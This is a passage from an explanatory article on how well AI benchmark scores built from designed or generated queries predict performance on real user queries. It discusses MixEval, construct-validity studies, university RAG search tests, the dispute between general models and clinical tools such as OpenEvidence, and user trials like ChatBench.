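| Natural wording | Students misspell words and use abbreviations | Rewrite real queries in the designer's style, keep the request the same, and run both versions |
| Scoring | The answer key for the students' queries lists one page when two would do | Have the same person grade answers from both sets without knowing which set each came from |
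| Leakage | The model saw the designed queries in training | Write new queries to the same plan and see whether the score falls |
| Chance | The sampled students' queries happened to be hard | Calculate an interval for the gap, or draw another sample |

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. If A answered 200 real queries and 200 designed ones, with 50 designed queries in each cell, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 19 points, so the gap may be due to chance. With 1,000 queries of each kind, the interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. The reweighted score is uncertain mainly because half its weight falls on the cell of short, answerable queries, so the designer should put more queries in that cell.

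Grading the real queries cell by cell can show where the gap arises. If A does as well as expected in every cell except short answerable queries, the whole gap comes from that cell. Those queries make up half of real use, so A must score 16 points lower on them than on the designer's versions (44% instead of 60%). The university can then run the other tests on that cell alone.

A gap of zero wouldn't prove the assumption behind reweighting, because two errors can cancel out. Tidy wording might raise A's score on the designed queries by 8 points while an overly strict answer key lowers it by 8.

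### Matching existing items to real queries

A benchmark builder can match individual real queries to similar existing items instead of reweighting whole cells. For *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find about two million user queries in text collected from the web. They matched queries from this set to the most similar items in a pool of existing benchmarks. The resulting 4,000 items follow the topics people ask about but have answer keys. The researchers then picked 1,000 of the harder items for a second version, MixEval-Hard.

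The MixEval paper compares its results with the rankings from visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. Spearman's ρ was 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard, higher than for any other benchmark the paper examined. This agreement depended on matching individual benchmark questions to real user queries. When questions were chosen at random instead, with as many from each source benchmark as in MixEval, the correlation was much lower, and barely better than with equal numbers from every benchmark.

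Similar topics weren't enough to produce a similar ranking. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions from Google searches, and its topics overlap heavily with those of real queries, but its correlation with the Arena was only 0.37. GSM8K contains only grade-school mathematics, yet its correlation was 0.78. Ni and colleagues suggest that difficulty also matters and may partly explain the advantage of MixEval-Hard.

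The correlations are also high partly because the models range widely, from GPT-4o down to small models that any reasonable test would rank near the bottom. Among the six models that Arena visitors rated highest, the ρ calculated from the published scores is only 0.37 for MixEval and 0.77 for MixEval-Hard. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and several had nearly equal ratings. But buyers usually choose among the top few models, and the overall correlation is a poor guide to how well a benchmark distinguishes between those.

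*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) finds benchmark items that match a written description of a use. A language model writes sample questions for that use, a search finds similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and a second pass removes items that are clearly off topic. The tool can expose gaps in coverage. A judge model rated 86.7% of the retrieved items relevant for writing a function in Python, but only 10% for the programming language Go. A company that writes in Go would therefore learn little from a high "programming" score on these suites.

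The researchers also tested whether retrieved items rank eight models in the same order as a benchmark made for the same use. Because there were few retrieved items, they drew equally small samples from the dedicated benchmark and checked how well those reproduced its full ranking. The retrieved items did nearly as well as these samples for some uses, but partly reversed the ranking for others. On questions about Hinduism, some of the best models on a multiple-choice test came nearly last on passage-completion items.

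Diddee and colleagues found that items on the same topic often required different things of the model. Under "solving puzzles", one item involves counting objects in a row, while another is a request for help with a first crossword. Some items may also have been less relevant than the judge model's ratings suggested. Across the uses in this comparison, people gave the items an average relevance of 0.58 out of 1, compared with the judge's 0.88. Both averages include the uses with the least relevant items, which the researchers later dropped.

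### Convergent and discriminant validity

A high correlation between two tests shows that they have something in common, but not what it is. Psychologists therefore check whether tests of the same ability give similar results (convergent validity) and whether tests of different abilities give less similar ones (discriminant validity). If a reading test correlates as strongly with a mathematics test as with another reading test, it may not be measuring reading in particular.

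Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both patterns by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then left out four on which the models' scores hardly differed and four on which the prompt format distorted the rankings.

Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often disagreed. Correlations were frequently close to zero or negative among benchmarks for bias and among those for refusing harmful requests. The benchmarks could still be sound, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

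Benchmarks of the same capability ranked models similarly, but most didn't distinguish that capability from others. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Refusal benchmarks did show the intended contrast, because models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on benchmarks that penalize refusing harmless ones.

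A benchmark's rankings of models can agree more with those of another group of benchmarks than with those of its own. BBQ, a test of bias, asks questions such as which of two people is strong when the text says only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may name one of them because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The average correlations differed by 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23.

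The scoring method also affected which benchmarks agreed. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly each pair would correlate. Using a language model as a judge in both benchmarks strongly predicted a higher correlation (coefficient 0.526). Once they accounted for this, measuring the same concept no longer did.

If one language model grades both of the university's sets, the rankings may agree because that model gives higher scores to some chatbots' writing styles. The university can check for this by having people grade a sample from each set. It can also score two abilities separately on both sets, such as finding the right page and admitting that no page has the answer. The chatbots' ranking for admitting this on the designer's queries should be closer to their ranking for the same ability on the students' queries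 than to their ranking for finding pages on the designer's queries. If it isn't, the way the designer built the set is probably affecting the results more than the ability is.

Two tests may also agree because some models are better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the performance a model's size would predict. Kearns also ran a standard factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could produce the correlations. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

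Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects the size of the language model, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities. In that model, the three largest abilities account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But a version that left out size and kept the same S-shaped relation between ability and score gave almost the same split, so the split seems to depend more on the S-shaped relation than on size. Kearns's model predicted scores on tasks not used to fit it with a lower average error than an existing method (1.156 against 1.473), but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.637).

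The general pattern is even stronger in recent models. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) examined 96 model configurations with scores on all of 12 benchmarks, four of which were meant to represent paid work. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor. Three factors predicted their scores slightly better than one with the statistical methods that fit best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. Strongly correlated benchmarks may therefore still measure somewhat different things.

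The university should expect a high correlation even if its two sets have nothing in common except that both depend on general ability. In that case, if each set correlates at 0.9 with general ability, they will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, with each other. To learn more, the university can check whether the designer's queries predict results on the students' queries better than a general leaderboard does, as *RehearsalBench* did for company changes. It can also compare chatbots of similar general ability, although it may be hard to find enough of them.

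Neither check would reveal a flaw that both sets share. For example, if the university keeps only the student queries that the documents answer, and the designer writes only queries of that kind, the two sets may agree perfectly. A chatbot that invents an answer whenever the documents contain none could still come first on both.

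## What happened when the same systems took both kinds of test

Only a few studies have run the same systems on users' real queries and on queries written for a test. None of those described here systematically varied the features of the written queries. They therefore show how well scores on generated or exam-style questions carry over to real queries, but provide little evidence about how well scores on a good structured set would. Three of the studies concern search and RAG systems. Two others, from 2026, compared AI tools for doctors and reached opposite conclusions.

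### A university chatbot's search step

Kucia and Gawlik tested three versions of the search step in their university chatbot. Two use dense retrieval, which matches queries to documents by meaning, but store the documents in different databases (ChromaDB and Qdrant). The third also uses Qdrant but combines dense retrieval with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the exact words they share with the query. This combination is called hybrid search.

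The chatbot hadn't launched, so it had no logs. The researchers instead compared the 322 queries from their student survey with the 1,851 questions that Gemini Notebook generated.

| | Generated questions | Students' queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Number of different pages that answer them | 165 | 53 |
| Share answered by the most requested page | 5.5% | 25.3% |
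| Share with no single page as the answer | 0% | 49% |

Two students at the faculty who had assembled the chatbot's documents matched the student queries to pages. They found no suitable page for 157 of the 322, because these queries needed live data or personal information, or were too vague. The search scores cover only the other 165, which aren't typical of the whole set. Every query about the academic calendar had a suitable page, but the two topics students asked about most had lower coverage, with pages for only 47% of queries about class schedules and 30% of those about syllabuses and electives.

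The table gives Hit@5, the share of queries for which the right page is among the first five results.

| Search step | Generated questions | Students' queries | Fall (points) | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, dense | 82.0% | 52.7% | 29.3 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, dense | 84.9% | 54.5% | 30.4 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 89.6% | 52.7% | 36.9 | 2.70 |

The difference in size between the two sets doesn't explain the fall. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, and the hybrid version never scored below 82.4%. The mix of topics can't fully explain it either, because scores fell in six of the seven largest categories the sets share. The exception was class schedules, where a broad keyword is enough to find the main schedule page and the generated questions were needlessly complicated.

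The best score on the students' queries was 54.5%, which always returning the five most requested pages would also achieve. This rule has an unfair advantage because it requires knowing in advance which pages these students wanted, but the score alone still gives no reason to think the search is better than the rule. The rule does far worse on the generated questions, so the high scores there can't come mainly from returning popular pages.

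A buyer would also choose differently depending on the test set. On the generated questions, adding BM25 to the Qdrant version raised the score by 4.7 points. On the students' queries, this hybrid version scored 1.8 points lower than the version without BM25 and took 1.7 times as long. Kucia and Gawlik conclude that the ranking inverts, but 1.8 points is only three queries (87 right instead of 90). If only the first result counts, the hybrid version is ahead by one query on the students' set.

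The safer conclusion is that the gain from BM25 didn't show up on real queries. If BM25 fixed six of the students' queries and broke nine, for example, the 95% interval for its effect would run from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 3, so a small benefit would still be possible. The published figures for the hybrid version also need checking, because on the students' queries they match those of the ChromaDB version to three decimal places on all five measures in the paper. Such a close match would be very surprising for two systems that search differently.

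Kucia and Gawlik attribute the lost gain to length, because BM25 works best when a query contains many of the words on the page. This is plausible, but the students' queries also differ from the generated ones in topic and vocabulary. The survey may also have exaggerated the difference in length, since people may put less effort into a form than into a conversation with a chatbot. Testing the explanation would require running a structured set with short and long versions of the same requests, both with and without BM25.

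### Levels and ranks

Every version scored about 30 points or more lower on the students' queries. The ranking may also differ between the two tests, because the hybrid version lost its lead. This can happen when the easier questions help some systems more than others.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) looks for both problems in data from the 2023 round of TREC, a long-running series of contests in which research groups submit search systems and assessors judge the results. Of the 82 queries that year, 51 were real, 18 were written by GPT-4, and 13 were written by T5, an older language model. Both human assessors and GPT-4 judged how relevant the retrieved passages were.

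Systems of all types tended to score higher on the generated queries. In a regression that adjusts for query length and difficulty, GPT-4's queries raised NDCG by 0.059 when people judged the results. GPT-4 also rated results higher than the human assessors did, by an average of about 0.28 on a four-point scale. The order of the systems was more consistent than their scores, with moderate to high Kendall's τ between the generated and human test sets.

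Rahmani and colleagues also report that GPT-4's queries and judgments favor systems that use GPT models. Such a bias would be a serious fault in a substitute for real queries, because it would change how systems rank. The paper's regression offers some support for a bias in the judgments. GPT-4's judgments gave GPT-based systems an extra 0.032 on mean average precision, a measure of how high relevant passages rank. The extra 0.018 on NDCG could easily be chance (p = 0.254). The regression doesn't test whether GPT-4's queries favor GPT-based systems when people judge the passages. The evidence for that comes from plots of results on just 18 queries.

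*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) reports that human and synthetic questions can rank systems alike for one kind of decision but differently for another. The study used four collections of documents. Two came from the software company Pegasystems, with 94 and 99 queries that people had put to the company's chatbots. An expert had removed queries that weren't relevant or sensible. The other two came with human-written questions from public datasets about Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote another 100 questions for each collection.

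The researchers first varied the search step and used the same model to write the answers. One version passed a single chunk of text to the model, the standard version passed up to five, and two others passed up to ten. These four versions ranked similarly on the human and generated questions. The average τ was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer, and 0.67 when they used a measure of similarity in meaning. A τ of 0.67 among four systems could easily arise by chance in one collection, but similar results across several collections are more convincing.

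Van Elburg and colleagues then kept the search step the same and compared five answer-writing models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. This time, the models often ranked differently on the two kinds of question, and some values of τ were negative. They suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific, and that GPT-4o's questions may favor its own style of answer.

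The sets of real queries may have a similar bias. For the company's two collections, the expert wrote the reference answers by editing the chatbots' original replies. A model that writes like those chatbots could therefore score well on wording without giving a better answer. When the two kinds of test rank different models first, the ranking from real queries isn't necessarily right.

The search versions may have been easier to rank because a model given more text usually did better on both kinds of question. Comparisons between models depend more on how the questions and reference answers are worded. This explanation would also fit the results from Hong and colleagues' support chatbot, where generated queries ranked four embedding models correctly by recall but raised all their scores. The hybrid search in Warsaw shows that generated questions aren't always safe for choosing search settings,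 because they can favor a method that depends on shared words.

Context precision scores in this study showed a difference in difficulty that was not visible in the rankings. Context precision is higher when the most relevant chunks come first in the search results. On the generated questions, every version scored high, even the one that returned a single chunk. That version did clearly worse on most of the human sets, which suggests that people's questions more often need information from several places. A developer who used the generated questions might decide that one chunk is enough. The average τ for this measure was only 0.08.

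### General models and clinical tools

The medical dispute began with a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The team, led from the New York hospital system NYU Langone Health, compared general models with two AI tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Makers of such tools often advertise that their products retrieve answers from trusted medical sources. Senior author Eric Oermann said the team wanted to find out whether this retrieval makes the answers better (news report reposted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip*, 2026).

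The preprint used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which resemble those in the US medical licensing exam, and 500 prompts from HealthBench. OpenAI made HealthBench from realistic health conversations, with scoring rubrics based on physicians' opinions. The preprint included no real queries from clinicians. These were added during peer review, as *Nature Medicine*'s *Peer Review File* (2026) shows. One reviewer objected that the general models might have seen both benchmarks in training, and that an OpenAI model was grading an OpenAI model on an OpenAI benchmark. The editor asked for an evaluation by clinicians who didn't know which system had written each answer.

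The researchers then took 100 queries that clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three rating each answer. The researchers also updated the general models and replaced the single HealthBench grader with a vote among three models, although these were the same three they were testing. *Nature Medicine* published the revised paper in June 2026.

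The scores on the two public benchmarks come from TechTarget and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the physicians' ratings come from the *Peer Review File*.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
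| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

All three general models beat both clinical tools on all three tests, but some of the gaps are small. Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by three questions out of 500, or 0.6 points. The researchers collected the clinical tools' answers to the public benchmarks in late 2025, while the general models' answers dated from February 2026. They ran the general models through APIs but used the clinical tools through a browser, because they had no API access to them. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.4 points between APIs and chat windows for the same prompts, much more than Claude's lead over OpenEvidence.

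The results on real queries are more persuasive, because the researchers queried all the systems in February 2026 and the queries had never been public. The individual ratings were noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89% to 95% of pairs of ratings were within a point of each other. But all 12 physicians gave the general models higher average ratings than the clinical tools. Any differences between systems in how often the physicians flagged harmful content or invented facts could be due to chance.

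The averages combine different weaknesses. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84. If the overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions, its other three scores averaged about 3.37, closer to the general models but still below them. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, so its average depends heavily on how the physicians rated refusals. If each refusal got the minimum of 1 on every dimension, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. A hospital might reasonably prefer a tool that answers well or not at all, but the overall score doesn't show that UpToDate might be one.

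The researchers also gave the 100 queries to Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. It scored 3.27, about the same as the two clinical tools.

### OpenEvidence's objections and the replies

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the paper, and Kucharski quotes three of its objections in *Benchmark bickering*. The company argued that other models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers. It also argued that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices, and said that OpenEvidence scored 20% worse in one case because it hadn't used a particular email header. Finally, it pointed out that the researchers added the clinicians' queries only after reviewers had criticized the public benchmarks.

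The first two objections are reasonable criticisms of MedQA and HealthBench. During peer review, the researchers acknowledged that models may have trained on both benchmarks and that OpenAI's models may have an advantage on HealthBench. They agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary. Neither objection explains the results on the clinicians' queries, because those queries were not in any public dataset and physicians graded the responses. The researchers added the queries late because the reviewers had asked for better evidence, so the late addition isn't a fault in itself.

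UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce it. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the researchers published their rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set, so outsiders can't check whether the 100 queries suit general models unusually well. This objection is stronger than the one about timing.

OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company said the researchers had asked for access to its API to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. It demanded a retraction and a public apology. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the team's institution required, and declined to comment further. Kucharski notes that outsiders can't assess some of the company's claims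 because they concern private events.

In 2025, according to Kucharski, OpenEvidence announced that its AI was the first to score 100% on the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026, three months after criticizing the paper, the company announced that its new Darwin model had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). These announcements don't make the objection about training data wrong, but if it is right, it may also apply to Darwin's score.

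### A comparison using OpenEvidence's own queries

The results of a second study, which came out shortly after the *Nature Medicine* paper, favored OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a set of 620 questions called Real-POCQi from queries that US physicians had sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. One question was what size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass.

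These real queries aren't a random sample of what physicians type into OpenEvidence. The researchers excluded follow-up messages, queries in other languages, and requests to translate, summarize or write documents. They then sampled 100 queries from each of 36 specialties, so the sample had as many queries from rare specialties as from common ones. Half of the sampled queries included information about a patient. Claude Opus 4.6 changed minor details in every query to protect privacy. The final set contains the queries that at least one physician finished rating.

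Physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which systems had written them. They judged which answer was more accurate, more useful, more complete and easier to verify, and which had better sources. A system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, with ties counting for neither side. For example, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%, a difference of 30.3 points. The figures below average each system's win differences against the other three. The researchers also ran the comparison on 187 HealthBench questions.

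| System | Accuracy, OpenEvidence queries (points) | Accuracy, HealthBench questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −8.0 |

OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria, by 26 to 39 points on its own users' queries. Short answers may partly explain GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was the shorter of the two in 83.4% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to prefer longer ones. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was still 17.2 points when its answer was the shorter one, so length doesn't explain its lead.

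OpenEvidence had a direct interest in the result, and it helped plan the data collection, emailed the physicians and paid those who took part. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, settled their analysis plan in advance, carried out the analysis without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. These precautions make it harder to bias the analysis, but they don't protect against bias in who responded. Of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed, 149 (1.2%) completed the survey.

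About half of those physicians had OpenEvidence accounts and may have liked its familiar style. Feng and colleagues analyzed the others separately and found that OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders. Familiarity may therefore have increased its lead but can't account for all of it. The physicians often disagreed with one another, as in the *Nature Medicine* study. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on how easy the answers were to verify.

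### Why two sets of real queries gave opposite results

Both studies used real queries from clinicians and had physicians grade the answers blind, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi study |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Clinicians using one hospital system's GPT | US physicians using OpenEvidence |
| Queries | 100, with identifying details removed | 620, sampled by specialty and lightly reworded |
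| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
| Grading | Each answer alone, on a 1-to-4 scale | Two answers side by side |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Browser, February 2026 | API, June 2026 |
| Public queries | Samples only | All |
| Higher-rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

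Each set of queries came from users of a product like the one that won. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use the two products for different purposes, which would give each product an advantage on its own users' queries. For example, Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. The two sets may also contain different kinds of task. Real-POCQi leaves out requests to write documents, but the NYU Langone set may well include some, because its rubric allows for answers written for patients.

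If clinicians choose a product because it is good at a task, its logs will contain more of the tasks it does well. A test built from one company's logs will then tend to favor that company's product, even if the queries are sampled at random. But in the NYU Langone study, Gemini scored highest and Claude did about as well as GPT, so any such advantage would have to apply to general models as a group, not just to GPT.

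The HealthBench results are the best evidence that the source of the queries isn't the whole explanation. Both studies used questions from HealthBench, yet OpenEvidence came more than 14 points behind every general model in one and ahead of them all in the other. The samples weren't identical, but neither came from OpenEvidence's users, so something else must explain at least part of the reversal. In the *Nature Medicine* study, a panel of models scored each answer against a rubric, while in the other, physicians chose between two answers. OpenEvidence may also have improved between late 2025 and June 2026. Newer general models are an unlikely explanation, because they should have made it harder for OpenEvidence to come out ahead, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies.

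The HealthBench results don't rule out an advantage from familiar queries either. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 10.6 points larger on its own users' queries than on HealthBench. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 23 points, so the advantage could be large or absent. The comparison is also only approximate, because the two sets of questions were apparently weighted differently. Every win for one system is a loss for another, so the four figures for each set should add up to zero if every pair of systems has equal weight. The figures for OpenEvidence's queries do, but those for HealthBench add up to −5.9.

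Neither study can show which kind of tool is better for clinicians in general, because neither sampled from everything clinicians ask. OpenEvidence might be better for a hospital whose staff mostly look up facts, and a general model for one whose staff want help with writing and difficult cases. Reweighting the results by a hospital's mix of tasks could help, but only if the graders' preferences match those of its staff.

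Giving both sets of queries to the same versions of every system would separate some of the explanations. The same physicians could grade all the answers twice, once by rating each answer alone and once by comparing pairs. If the winner changed with the queries, the likely reason would be the difference between the two groups of users, whereas a change with the grading method would point to the method. Real-POCQi's 620 questions are already available, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) has used all of them to test eight models. NYU Langone would have to provide its 100 queries.

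## What neither kind of query set captures about real use

A benchmark item ends when the answer is scored, but the person who asked still has to read the answer, perhaps ask again, and decide what to do. A student who types "Timetable?" and gets the right page may still open last year's file and go to the wrong room. A benchmark would count the answer as a success, whether the query came from a log or from a designer's table.

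Logs do contain follow-up messages, but a benchmark builder can't just replay them, because each message depends on the reply before it. Suppose a student wrote "Second year" because the old chatbot had asked which year she was in. If a new chatbot asks for her subject instead, "Second year" no longer makes sense as a reply. A stored conversation therefore suits only the system that produced it. The log also ends too early to show whether the student reached the lecture.

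### A medical trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

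The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had considered, until each group had given 600 responses. The researchers also put the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

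| Share that named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the models alone averaged 56.3%. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

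Because a query set has no control group, using one to rank these three models would not have shown that people named relevant conditions more often when they used none of them.

### Where the right answers were lost

Across the three models, the share fell by an average of 26 percentage points from the model alone to the conversation, and by at least 34 more from the conversation to the participant's answer. More than half of the loss therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

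Incomplete messages explain part of the first fall. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of the 16. Some of the fall may also come from what people wanted to know. The researchers asked the models for a list of conditions, but someone with a bad headache may ask only whether to go to the hospital.

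The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A structured query set with several wordings of the same symptoms could catch this kind of mistake.

The second fall is harder to detect with stored queries. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. That is barely better than the 34% or so they would have got by picking from the models' suggestions at random. A benchmark that checks whether the right condition appears somewhere in the reply would score the model as correct even if the user couldn't tell which suggestion was right.

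### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether medical exam questions would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions from the MedQA exam set that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, which isn't surprising, since MedQA is multiple-choice. More seriously, a model's exam score on a scenario's conditions was a poor guide to how people did on that scenario. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. With only about 24 exam questions per scenario, noise would have weakened any correlation, but noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

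Next, the researchers replaced the people with a language model that played the patient. It received the scenario and the two questions, chatted with one of the three models, and then answered the questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Both rates were well above the human results.

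The simulated patients were also too much alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten were right about the course of action or all ten were wrong, while people varied far more. The scenarios on which simulated patients named relevant conditions most often were no easier for people. Scores on the course of action were weakly related. With GPT-4o, people scored about 10 points higher on a scenario where the simulated patients scored 30 points higher. Each estimate rests on ten scenarios, so a somewhat stronger relationship is possible.

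The trial is closer to real use than an exam, but the researchers assigned the scenarios and paid participants £2.25 to act them out. Participants had a written description of the symptoms. Someone who is actually ill has to notice which symptoms matter, though they also have more reason to try. The models date from 2024, when the researchers collected the data, and are far behind those people use now. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details or making one clear recommendation, though higher exam scores don't show that they are. The trial's percentages are therefore not a reliable description of current chatbots.

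### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

The medical trial compared people's results with exam questions on similar topics. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made a closer comparison by giving people the benchmark questions themselves. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from the multiple-choice test MMLU. In the main study, 650 paid participants each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot's help, and earned a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Including two pilot studies, the dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

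A benchmark in effect represents a conversation in which the user enters the question and accepts the model's answer. Only 34% of the conversations went like this, even though participants could have copied the question from the screen.

MMLU usually requires the model to reply with a single letter. Scores from this method differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points. A more realistic format, in which the model replied freely and the researchers then extracted its answer, cut the difference to 10 points without involving any people.

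A buyer choosing from the benchmark alone would expect too much from the stronger model. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when each model answered freely on its own. When people used the models, the gap was only 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who had first tried the question themselves.

Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which participants got a question wrong while using GPT-4o, even though the model always got it right on its own. In more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Participants had often asked a related but vaguer question, for example by leaving out information needed for a calculation. Most of the errors therefore occurred without the model having given a correct answer, whereas in the medical trial more of the errors came after it had given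 one. The multiple-choice format may explain the difference, since matching a reply to one of four options is easier than choosing among several possible diseases.

People also corrected the models. With Llama, participants were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, those figures were 15% and 57%. Unlike in the medical trial, the chatbots helped. When participants answered a question alone and then again with a chatbot, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong. Some of that improvement may come from having a second try.

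Studies like this are expensive, so the researchers trained a user simulator on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the rest. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy on each question from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama. The untrained simulator, like the simulated patients, did too well because it didn't make the mistakes people make.

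But for Llama, letting the model answer freely gave a correlation of 0.61, so the trained simulator added little. The simulator was more useful for GPT-4o, where the model's own answers gave 0.49. A simulator trained on people answering exam questions may also poorly imitate people who have their own questions. A university that wanted simulated students would need some real conversations with students to train the simulator and others to check it.

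### The same prompt in a logged-in account

Most benchmarks send each query to a model that has no record of the user. In everyday use, a chatbot may draw on saved memories or earlier searches. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares the two settings. In the study, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers sent the same prompts many times to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through an API, without any history.

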